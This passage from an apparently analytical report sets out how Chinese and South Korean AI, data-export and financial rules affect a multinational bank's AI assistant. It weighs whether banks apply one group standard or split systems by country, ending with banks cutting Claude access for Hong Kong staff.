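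The same document told companies that build on someone else's model to use one that had already completed the filing. A company that only calls such a model can often register with the provincial office instead, which is a lighter procedure, but it must show users the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 filings and 105 registrations. The bank can therefore use a filed Chinese model and follow the short procedure, or use its global model and follow the long one. This is one reason firms use different models in China.

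The bank must also file its algorithm separately, under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The model filing covers training data and answers, while the algorithm filing records what the algorithm does and who runs it. The provider submits the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment through an online system within ten working days of starting the service. It must also report changes within ten working days and display its filing number. These steps are routine for a company that keeps good records, but when the supplier updates the model every few weeks, it is hard to tell which changes the company must report.

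### Labels on AI-generated content

The Interim Measures required labels on generated content "such as images and video". Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 also cover text, audio and virtual scenes, and a mandatory national standard sets the format. The rules require two kinds of label. Users can see or hear the first, such as a line at the start or end of a generated text, a notice beside the chat window or a spoken phrase in a recording. The second is in the file's metadata, which software can read, and identifies the provider and the item.

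For the bank's assistant, a permanent notice in the chat window would probably cover the conversation. If a customer downloads a repayment plan that the assistant wrote, the file needs its own visible label and the metadata. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first state the user's responsibilities in the user agreement, and must keep a log of the request for at least six months. The bank therefore has to build a labelling step into every export function.

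Social media platforms must also check the metadata of files that users upload and tell their audience when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A marketing video the bank made with AI in London may therefore carry a warning in China even if the bank forgot to add one.

Other duties continue for as long as the service operates. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. It must also set up a complaints channel and, during an inspection, explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. A bank that bought its model cannot explain this unless the supplier has agreed to help.

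The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. They refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for penalties. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Personal Information Protection Law allows the largest fines likely to concern a bank, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

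### How far the internal-use exemption reaches

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public in mainland China. The London bank's staff in Shanghai can therefore summarise internal meetings with a model that no Chinese regulator has reviewed, without filing under these rules.

The exemption is harder to apply when staff use an AI assistant to serve customers. If a call-centre employee reads the assistant's answer on a screen and explains it to a customer in her own words, the exemption plausibly applies because the customer receives a service from a person. If she pastes the answer into an online chat, the exemption probably does not apply, because the customer receives generated text just as if the assistant had replied directly. The Measures do not define "the public", so it is also unclear whether they cover a tool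 that only 40 corporate treasurers can use.

The exemption also removes only duties under the Interim Measures. A staff tool that handles customer data is still subject to the laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and to the financial regulators' rules. If the tool runs in Singapore, each prompt containing a customer's name sends personal information out of China. A bank may therefore still need the CAC's approval to transfer the data, even if it is exempt from the model filing.

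### Sending data out of China

The Personal Information Protection Law offers three main routes for sending personal information abroad. A company can pass a CAC security assessment, sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it, or obtain a certificate from an approved body. The CAC's March 2024 provisions determine which route applies. The numbers below refer to people, counted from 1 January each year.

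| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any quantity | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 1 million people or more, leaving aside sensitive information | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, leaving aside sensitive information | Standard contract or certificate |
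| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Other personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, which can include large financial institutions, generally need an assessment regardless of data volume. Important data means data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A company has to treat its data as important only if an authority has notified the company that the data is important or has included the data in a published list.

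The row on sensitive information matters most for a bank, because the law treats financial account details as sensitive. If the assistant sends conversations about the accounts of 12,000 Chinese customers to a regional data centre, the bank needs a security assessment, even though 12,000 people is a tiny share of a retail bank's customers. Storing the conversations in Shanghai doesn't remove this requirement if engineers in London can open them, because the CAC treats access from abroad as an export.

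China's 2024 provisions exempt transfers that are necessary to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as remittances, payments and account opening. When a customer in Shanghai sends money to London, for example, the recipient's bank needs the payment details. A multinational bank would struggle to use this exemption for an AI assistant hosted abroad, because the assistant could answer the same questions on a computer in China.

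The Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law also forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A bank's lawyers would need to determine whether this ban covers routine requests from its home supervisor. If it does, the bank cannot send a British examiner the assistant's Chinese conversation records without approval.

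In April 2025 China's central bank and five other authorities issued a compliance guide to clarify when financial firms may send data abroad. It should help most with established business such as payments.

### What Chinese financial regulators add

The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued data security measures in December 2024. They require firms to classify their data as core, important or general and to protect it accordingly. Firms must also manage their AI models centrally and be able to verify, audit and trace them. They must explain how data affects the results when they use AI in their business, and have a plan for replacing any AI application they have to withdraw. Separate data security measures from the People's Bank of China have applied to the business it oversees since June 2025.

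Financier Worldwide also lists opinions on asset management and two industry standards, one that specifies how to evaluate AI algorithms in finance and one that gives guidance on disclosing information about them. The 2018 opinions on asset management are more specific than the standards. A firm that uses AI to manage investments must report the model's main parameters and asset allocation logic to the regulator, and must intervene if the algorithm causes herd behaviour in the market.

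If a company makes a decision solely by automated means and it significantly affects a customer, the Personal Information Protection Law also lets the customer demand an explanation and refuse the decision. The London bank therefore needs loan officers in China who can decide an application afresh, rather than only forward the model's answer.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the detail is in an enforcement decree, which the president signed the day before (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of both. The Act also covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*).

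South Korea's AI Basic Act binds developers, which make AI and provide it to others, and deployers, which use a developer's AI to provide their own products or services, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Users, who receive those products or services, have no duties. The London bank would be a deployer when it offers the assistant in Seoul. It might also become a developer if it altered the model heavily, because the decree and guidelines treat some modification as development, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

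Most companies will encounter the transparency duty first. A company that provides generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the service uses it, for instance in the contract, the terms of service or an on-screen notice. It must also mark generated output. A watermark that only a machine can read may be enough for ordinary output, but generated content that is hard to tell from reality (a deepfake) needs a label that people can recognise.

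South Korean guidance treats output that stays within a service differently from output that leaves it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary for American exporters, says that a chatbot can rely on a logo, pop-up or notice in its interface, while images, video or audio that users can download need clearer marking. The bank can therefore use roughly the same chat notice as in China, translated into Korean. No notice or label is needed where the use of AI is obvious, or where the company uses it only for its own internal business.

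### High-impact AI and the question of loans

South Korea places heavier duties on high-impact AI, defined as systems that companies use in certain fields and that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The fields listed in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, transport and school assessment. The item relevant to finance covers judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments".

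A company must check before launch whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. When the ministry published the draft decree, it said that confirmation would normally take 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. If the AI is high-impact, the company must:

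- make and run a risk management plan
- make and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results
- protect users
- have people manage and supervise the AI
- keep documents that prove all this for five years.

It must also post the main points on its website or at its premises, with the names and contact details of the people in charge, but can leave out trade secrets. Assessing the AI's effect on fundamental rights is voluntary, though government agencies give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

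Loan scoring is the obvious example of high-impact AI in a bank, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act clearly covers it. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, reports how Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, explained the problem at a seminar in November. The Act binds companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own scoring model provides customers with loans but not with the AI, so it could conclude that it is neither a developer nor a deployer and need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang did not endorse this reading, and urged the government to close the gap because people who do not know about the AI cannot contest its result.

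Shin & Kim read the Act more broadly. They give the example of a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening, which they count as both a developer and a deployer of high-impact AI. The example doesn't settle Kang's point, because the company could be screening loans for other lenders. Lawmakers named loan assessment in the Act, so they probably didn't mean to leave out banks that assess loans with their own software. Until the ministry or a court decides, it is safer for a bank to treat its scoring model as high-impact.

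The same doubt affects criticism of the Act. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that the Act spares most businesses that use AI but do not build it. That criticism is fair when a company uses AI only internally. It is less convincing for the bank's assistant, because a deployer that offers generative AI to customers must give them notice, no matter who built the model.

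The boundaries of loan assessment are also unclear. Kang asked whether it covers insurance pricing and automated investing, and how a company should classify AI that only gives a loan officer a score. For AI that only gives a score, Kang said, the company has to look at how much the score influenced the result. The London bank's assistant, which helps people fill in forms, is probably not high-impact. It could become high-impact, even with the same underlying model, if the bank later lets it rank applications by how likely they are to succeed.

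The draft decree proposed reducing some duplicate compliance work. A deployer would be treated as having met its duties if the developer had already met them. Similar measures taken under other laws would also count, so a bank could rely partly on its work for financial regulators where the measures are similar.

### Large models, foreign providers and fines

Separate safety duties apply to AI that was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), uses the most advanced technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely. Its provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the ministry. The European Union's comparable threshold is one-tenth as high. These duties fall on the few companies that train the largest models, not on the London bank, which only buys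 one. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the two sets of duties can overlap. A very large model that assesses loans could therefore be subject to both.

A foreign provider with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year
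- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year.

A provider must also appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring a corrective order. The draft decree's fourth test instead covered companies that the ministry had asked for data after an incident. The representative deals with the ministry on safety reports, requests for confirmation and high-impact duties. IAPP described the thresholds as high enough to exempt all but the largest technology companies. The first and third tests fit that description, but a moderately successful AI company could meet the second, which is US$6.6 million in AI revenue. A bank with an office in Seoul needs no representative, however large it is.

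The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$21,000 according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: giving no advance notice, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying a corrective order. A company that labels its output badly or has no risk management plan would therefore be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would cost a large company far more than the fine.

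Even these sanctions are mostly on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, which could end as early as 22 January 2027. During this period, it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or serious human rights violations. The grace period does not exempt companies from their duties, which have applied since the law took effect. A customer who sues a bank over an unexplained refusal during this time could point out that the bank had been breaking the law.

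### What has changed since the Act took effect

South Korea's parliament amended the AI Basic Act before it came into force. KLRI (2026), the English database of the country's legislation institute, dates the amendment to 20 January 2026. Some provisions applied two days later, and the rest applied from 21 July, along with changes to the Act's enforcement decree, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explained. The amendment mainly concerns the national AI strategy committee, support for specialists, public purchasing of AI and help for people who find AI hard to use. It left companies' main duties unchanged. When the July provisions took effect, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that the criteria for high-impact AI were still an issue for industry.

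South Korea's AI Basic Act may change further. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, none of which had passed by then. One would make companies fix the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Another would require developers to add machine-readable labels and deployers to add visible ones. A third would bring AI that assigns work to employees into the high-impact category. Not all the proposed changes would add obligations, since one bill would also drop the label for minor edits such as colour correction. A bank designing its Korean controls now would do well to keep the labelling function easy to change.

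### Network separation in Korean finance

An older rule affects AI at South Korean financial firms more than the Basic Act does. After a cyberattack in March 2013 paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) required financial firms to cut their internal networks off from the internet. The regulation on electronic finance requires them to physically separate their data-centre systems from outside networks and to keep employees' work computers from connecting directly to the internet.

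Most advanced AI models run on the supplier's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. The London bank's Seoul office therefore cannot connect its customer records to such a model without an exemption. It could put a chatbot without access to customer records on its public website, but a useful assistant has to look up balances and applications in the internal network. The bank can avoid the problem by running a model in its own data centre, but it then needs its own hardware and a model with downloadable weights, which may be weaker than the one it uses elsewhere.

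The FSC began to loosen the rule in August 2024 under a multi-stage plan. Firms could apply to use generative AI over the internet as an "innovative financial service", a temporary exemption of up to two years that the FSC can extend. Applicants must accept extra security conditions. In December 2024 the FSC approved the first ten generative AI services, from nine firms. A later stage would replace the detailed rules with a new law that sets security goals and holds firms responsible for the results.

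At first, firms also needed individual exemptions to use cloud software, such as online document editors, inside the internal network. In January 2026 the financial authorities proposed a general exception for such software, unless it processes customers' identification numbers or personal credit information. Generative AI with access to customer accounts would therefore still need its own exemption.

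An exemption covers a particular firm and service. If the bank gets one for its assistant and then wants to use the same model to help loan officers, it has to check whether the exemption extends to that use. Exemptions also expire, so the bank has to plan for the possibility that the Seoul office will lose its connection to a model the rest of the group still uses.

The FSC's guidance on AI is softer, consisting of supervisory expectations much like those in Singapore and Hong Kong. Chambers describes a series of guidelines on developing, implementing and securing AI, the first from 2021. In December 2025 the FSC presented a revised version that combines them under seven principles, including governance, reliability and security. Another principle treats AI as an aid, so people remain responsible for the decisions it supports.

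Binding rules on credit data protect borrowers more firmly. Under South Korea's credit information law, people can ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment, and they can submit information in their favour and request a new calculation. The law applies whether or not the lender "provides" AI, so it already closes part of the gap that Kang described, at least for borrowers who know to ask.

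### Paperwork and changes to the system

Many of these duties require documents but no changes to the assistant. Examples are China's algorithm filing, the standard contract for data exports, the appointment of a Korean representative and the publication of a risk plan. Meeting these duties can still be slow. A Chinese security assessment of a data export may delay a launch by months, even though it requires no engineering work.

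Labelling requires only small changes to the product. The bank's engineers have to add a notice to the chat window, put labels and metadata into exported files and, in China, keep logs of unlabelled copies. They can build this once and switch it on by country. South Korea's requirement that people supervise high-impact AI costs more over time, because supervisors need a way to pause or overrule the system and the time to do so.

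China's model filing affects which model the bank can use and which questions the assistant refuses. China's limits on data exports affect where the bank stores conversations and who in the group can read them. South Korea's network separation affects whether the assistant can reach a model over the internet. Each of these rules can force the bank to change what the assistant runs on.

China's data rules and South Korea's network rule both push the bank towards local systems, but for different reasons, so a solution for one country may fail in the other. Running a model in a Shanghai cloud keeps Chinese customers' data in China. The same arrangement in Seoul would keep Korean data in South Korea but could still break the network rule, because it would connect the bank's internal systems to an outside network.

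## The case that firms raise all offices to one standard

Some scholars and practitioners expect a firm facing six sets of requirements to write one rulebook that meets the strictest. On this view, the London bank has to build the strictest version anyway if it wants to stay in the strictest market. Using that version elsewhere costs little, while every weaker version needs its own tests, instructions and staff who know how it differs. A weaker version is also awkward to defend. If the assistant misleads a borrower in Sydney, the bank will have to explain why customers in Singapore had a safeguard that Australians did not.

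### California cars and European rules

The argument comes from research on environmental policy. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel disputed the belief that open trade makes governments compete by weakening their rules. California had led the United States on car emission standards since the early 1970s. Carmakers that already met its limits had reason to accept them elsewhere, because they could then sell one design while less prepared rivals struggled. Vogel called this upward pull the "California effect". *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing a book inspired by Vogel's, reported that virtually all scholars who had studied the "race to the bottom" disputed it.

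The evidence for a race to the top is more mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a study of car emission standards, found evidence consistent with the effect among developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined overall pollution control costs in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The effect may therefore depend on the product. A carmaker saves money by building one design, but a company can cut emissions at a plant in one state without changing its plants in another. Neither study tested whether a company applied one standard in all its offices, which is the claim about banks and AI.

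Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union spreads its rules abroad without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules, and they often follow them everywhere to avoid the cost of complying with several regimes. Bradford calls this the *de facto* Brussels effect. The *de jure* effect occurs when foreign governments copy the rules, sometimes because local companies that already comply ask them to.

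### Bradford's five conditions in four markets

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

- a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the skill and powers to write rules and enforce them
- the political will to make those rules strict
- targets that cannot move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital
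- products or conduct that are costly to split between markets.

Only China clearly passes the test of market size. Singapore has about six million people, Australia about 28 million and South Korea about 52 million, and a global bank could survive leaving any one of them. But population understates Singapore's importance in finance, since many banks run their regional business from there.

All four jurisdictions have capable regulators. MAS and APRA can examine a bank, order changes and raise its capital requirement. South Korea's science ministry has less experience with its AI Basic Act, which is less than a year old, and has suspended most fines. Bradford doubted in 2021 that China would soon produce a "Beijing effect", partly because regulatory capacity depends on income per person and Chinese consumers were not yet rich enough to demand strict protection. That judgement has not held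 up well for AI, since China has built a system of filings, security assessments and labels faster than most richer countries.

The four jurisdictions are strict about different things. Singapore stands out for breadth, because MAS covers every form of AI in every financial firm, and Australia for its limits on how long a critical operation may be disrupted. South Korea requires companies to publish who is in charge of high-impact AI. China's rules are the strictest overall, but many of them concern political content. Bradford points out that companies do not adopt China's rules on online speech elsewhere. The London bank has no reason to make its Sydney assistant refuse questions that only Chinese officials consider sensitive.

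Whether regulated business can move to another jurisdiction depends partly on the customer. A family in Seoul that wants a mortgage has to borrow from a lender there, so South Korean rules protect it wherever the bank has its head office. A wealthy client with an investment account in Singapore can open one in Hong Kong, and a bank can move a trading desk. Bradford gives finance as the standard example of business that moves away when rules become burdensome. The argument that firms raise all offices to one standard is therefore stronger for retail banking than for wholesale business.

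The last condition, that splitting a standard is difficult or expensive, explains the most in Bradford's theory. The obstacle can be economic, as with the carmakers, or legal or technical, and a company may keep one standard just to protect its brand. Governance is hard to split because, if the bank kept six separate AI inventories with different definitions, head office could not add them up. The assistant itself is easier to split, and China's data export rules and South Korea's network separation may force the bank to do so.

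Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made a similar distinction in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which applied Bradford's theory to the EU's proposed AI Act. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity were particularly likely to spread through companies. Credit-scoring systems were less likely to follow one standard because their markets tend to be regional. A model that predicts defaults in Osaka needs Japanese data, so a bank builds it separately whatever the rules are. They noted that companies already often make separate products for China.

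If all five conditions are necessary, none of the four markets qualifies. China is large enough but doesn't have the kind of rules that firms want to copy, and the other three are too small. Supporters of levelling up can reasonably reply that market size matters because a company compares the value of staying with the cost of complying, and some requirements cost very little. An extra field in an inventory won't drive a bank out of Singapore, so even a small market can affect what the group form looks like. Singapore can also influence group standards more directly because, according to Digital Policy Alert, the MAS guidelines apply on a group basis. For a group with its head office in Singapore, that probably means MAS will ask about offices abroad.

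### How a bank builds one set of controls

A control is a check or procedure that staff must follow, such as testing a model before launch. To build a common set of controls, the bank's compliance staff list every authority's requirements and their sources. They group equivalent requirements, write one control to meet the strictest in each group, and add local controls for any requirements that don't fit a group.

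Hong Kong, South Korea and China, for example, all want customers to know when they are dealing with AI, and the HKMA asks for the fullest explanation. Firms can meet most of these expectations with one control. Every assistant shows a permanent notice, before the first message, saying that it is AI, what it is for and what it can get wrong. Only the China office adds the metadata that China requires in exported files, because no other office needs it.

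Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes a similar method for combining European law with international standards. A company first builds a central inventory of its AI systems and classifies each one. It then writes reusable controls for each level of risk, with a common core and adjustable settings for each jurisdiction. Next it designs its evidence so that one test report can serve an auditor, an internal committee and a regulator. Finally it updates the controls as laws and systems change.

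Two of Dhiman's rules prevent common mistakes. First, the company links every control to the legal clauses it is based on, so it can find the controls to revise when a regulator changes a clause. Second, it records each legal classification separately and never averages it with its own risk rating. A credit-scoring system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, with the legal duties that follow, even if the bank's tests show that it rarely causes harm. Dhiman's model is conceptual, and he did not test it in a working company. His claim that it saves duplicated effort is plausible, but he does not quantify the saving.

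### An AI inventory at the strictest level

One inventory can combine the different lists that authorities in Singapore, Japan and Australia want. Singapore sets its scope, because MAS's draft called for an accurate and comprehensive record of all AI use cases, as Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) summarised it. The London bank could write the control like this:

*Before any office starts to use an AI system, the manager responsible enters the use in the group inventory. The manager confirms the entry every year and updates it whenever the model, supplier or purpose changes. The group keeps each entry for five years after the use ends.*

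The five years come from South Korea's rule on high-impact AI. The bank applies the period everywhere because no other office has a reason to delete the entries sooner, provided they contain no customer data. The entries themselves could look like this:

| What the entry records | Where the demand comes from | Which offices fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, responsible manager, offices and customers affected | MAS guidelines | All |
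| Rating of possible harm, with reasons | MAS guidelines; Japan's model risk principles | All |
| Models and versions behind the use, and date of last independent validation | Japan's model risk principles | All |
| Supplier, and whether a critical operation depends on it | Australia's CPS 230 | All |
| Whether the use is high-impact, and why | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Seoul |
| Filing numbers and date of the last change reported | China's algorithm and model filing rules | Mainland China |
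| Whether the privacy policy must mention the use | Australia's Privacy Act | Australia |

The last row shows a sensible limit to levelling up. Australia's privacy duty covers programs as simple as scoring formulas, and listing all such programs in every office would add thousands of entries that no authority outside Australia has asked for. The bank's Australian office can keep a supplementary list instead.

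Levelling up also adds work inside the common part. Suppose the group has 2,000 AI uses, of which 300 could do serious harm, and a full entry takes six hours. Full entries for every use would take 12,000 hours, but one-hour entries for the minor uses would cut the total to 3,500. ASIFMA asked MAS for this kind of tiering and warned that a full record of every use would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It also asked whether several AI agents that run on one underlying system need separate entries. A cautious group would list them separately, since one agent may only read account data while another can make payments.

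### What international standards and mappings contribute

A bank can base the common core on ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI, and its annex contains 38 controls. An accredited body can certify an organisation against the standard, usually for three years with an annual audit. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, an April 2026 release from the Singapore government agency EnterpriseSG, described a national programme to adopt the standard and accredit certifiers.

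The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not lead to a certificate. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. Singapore has AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), its media and technology regulator.

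Published mappings, often called crosswalks, show which parts of these documents correspond. NIST (2023) worked with IMDA to map its framework to AI Verify, and NIST (2025) did the same for the generative AI profile. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers ISO/IEC 42001. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a mapping shows users how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. A bank whose New York office already follows the NIST framework can therefore use that office's records as a starting point in Singapore.

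Items paired in these mappings can correspond only loosely, as with AI inventories. NIST's item Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems. The mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits to Microsoft, pairs that item with ISO guidance on documenting data, tools, computing and staff. AI Verify Foundation pairs the ISO controls on those resources with one item in AI Verify. But a company could document the resources of every system it knows about and still miss one recently bought in Jakarta. Compliance staff can use a mapping to find related provisions, but they still have to compare the texts.

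Mappings also have limited legal value because they connect voluntary documents. Singapore's digital minister said in 2025 that mappings would make it easier for businesses in Singapore and the United States to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Neither of the mapped frameworks creates such obligations by itself, and a match with AI Verify does not establish that a bank meets the MAS guidelines. Dhiman writes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification likewise shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system, not that a particular credit model complies with the law.

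### Evidence that banks centralise

The most direct evidence is that ASIFMA's members asked MAS to let global or regional committees oversee AI risk, and to let the responsible senior officer be a regional appointee who works outside Singapore. Many of these firms probably already ran AI governance that way or planned to. But ASIFMA was lobbying for permission to rely on central frameworks, so it had a reason to present them as normal, and it did not say how many of its members have them.

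Banks' disclosures fit this account but give little detail. In February 2025 Piyush Gupta, then chief executive of DBS, said the bank used more than 800 AI models across 350 use cases. A bank can publish such totals only if it collects the numbers centrally. The totals do not show whether the Taiwan and India offices test their models as thoroughly as the Singapore office does.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 financial firms in Britain in 2024, and 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework. This is good evidence that large firms assign responsibility for AI, at least in London. ASIC's review found weaker arrangements at Australian firms. Neither study compared offices of the same group, so neither tests whether firms raise all their offices to one standard.

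Consultancies describe a trend towards centralisation with more confidence. KPMG wrote in its Hong Kong banking report for 2026 that most banks had let AI spread wherever a team wanted it, and that many of the largest were now bringing it under central governance. The firm based this on discussions with an unstated number of banks. It also sells advice on AI governance, and the article ends with an invitation to hire it. KPMG may still be right that AI spread without central control, since consultants see inside many banks, but its claim about how many are now centralising deserves less trust.

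### Where the strictest rule comes from

A bank that applies one high standard across Asia may be doing so because of EU rules rather than Asian ones. The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that place systems on the European market. It lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, with duties on documentation, logging, human oversight and data quality. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching those duties and 7% for banned practices. South Korea's maximum fine is far smaller. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, notes that multinational groups and technology suppliers increasingly write EU requirements into contracts and governance. Similarly, a Singapore subsidiary might follow a European rule because its parent or software supplier does.

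American influence has come more from bank supervisors than from the NIST framework. The framework is voluntary, and in 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced its original AI law, which had recognised the framework as a basis for a legal defence. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that called on banks to keep an inventory of their models and validate them independently. Japan's FSA issued similar principles ten years later, and an American bank in Tokyo may already have met most of them.

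This objection weakens the claim that Asian authorities set the standard, but not the claim that groups have one. European law is also not stricter on every point. Singapore's MAS is stricter on how much an inventory must cover, because it includes low-risk uses that the AI Act leaves largely unregulated. Hong Kong's SFC is stricter on when a person must check investment advice. A group that adopts the strictest rule on each point therefore ends up with a mixture of European and Asian requirements.

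The mixture can also help show whose rules are driving the change. If the London bank adds the AI tool that tidies up minutes in its Frankfurt office to its group inventory, Singapore's rules are a more likely cause than the EU's. Dates are less helpful because the EU has postponed its duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, less than two months after MAS's first deadline. A bank that finishes its inventory that autumn could be preparing for either.

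### When offices apply the same policy differently

Offices may not follow a common policy in practice. Suppose the Singapore office reports 190 uses of AI and the Sydney office, with as many staff doing similar work, reports 14. Sydney's managers probably have not filled in the form, or do not count the AI features in software they bought, though the office may use less AI. Both inventories would look complete to head office because each office returned one.

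Reports from the region suggest that such gaps are common. In March 2026, Regulation Asia's *AI Risk & Governance* coverage included a report that found financial institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong struggling to match their AI ambitions with governance. KPMG warns that a bank may have dozens of AI products that depend on the same few models or cloud platforms, and that few institutions can see all these dependencies. If the group inventory leaves out half the products in one office, the bank will underestimate how much of its business stops when one supplier fails.

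An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that every office meets the group's standard, because an organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The bank could certify its London headquarters and leave out Seoul. Internal audit can get better evidence from records that local managers do not control. Auditors can compare the inventory with software invoices and with network logs that show which staff connect to AI services. They can also ask each office for the test reports behind ten randomly chosen entries. If Sydney cannot find seven of its ten, it is working to a lower standard than the group policy sets.

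## The case that firms run separate systems in separate countries

The case for separate systems is that head office can require every office to test a model in the same way but cannot always give every office the same model. Applying a stricter policy everywhere does not help when the obstacle is the model, the data or the network. Even under a very strict AI policy, the London bank's global model would still have no filing in China, its engineers would still need a lawful way to read Shanghai customers' conversations, and its Seoul office would still need an exemption to connect internal systems to an outside model.

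AI companies add another obstacle by choosing which territories to serve. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which covers its programming interface, lists Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia but not mainland China or Hong Kong. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI therefore has no supported access in two of the six markets, whatever local supervisors require.

### Goldman Sachs and Claude in Hong Kong

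In April 2026 the American bank Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic. The bankers had used Claude through an internal AI platform, according to Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT stayed on the platform. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted their contract strictly and concluded that staff in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. Reuters could not independently establish the reason, and Goldman declined to comment.

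No Hong Kong rule is known to have required this. The HKMA, which has pressed banks to use AI in some areas, also declined to comment. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong. Private Banker International explained that multinationals had been able to work around such limits by using global contracts and hosting the activity outside China.

JPMorgan followed in June, removing Claude from the drop-down list of approved models for its Hong Kong staff. The reported reason was again the wording of Anthropic's terms. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) says two such decisions are the kind of pattern that tends to precede an industry norm. Two banks are weak evidence for that, and both explanations come from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. In April, Reuters could not confirm whether any other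 bank had acted.

A third case shows what a firm risks if it does nothing. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX cut off Claude in early August for staff who were in Hong Kong or passing through China, after losing access to its corporate account, according to 信報財經新聞's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. OKX acknowledged that some Hong Kong staff might not have fully complied with Anthropic's regional policy, and said it would send their requests to other models where necessary. It has since regained the account. If a whole group shares one account, a few dozen users in Hong Kong can cause thousands of colleagues elsewhere to lose access, so blocking Hong Kong protects the other offices.

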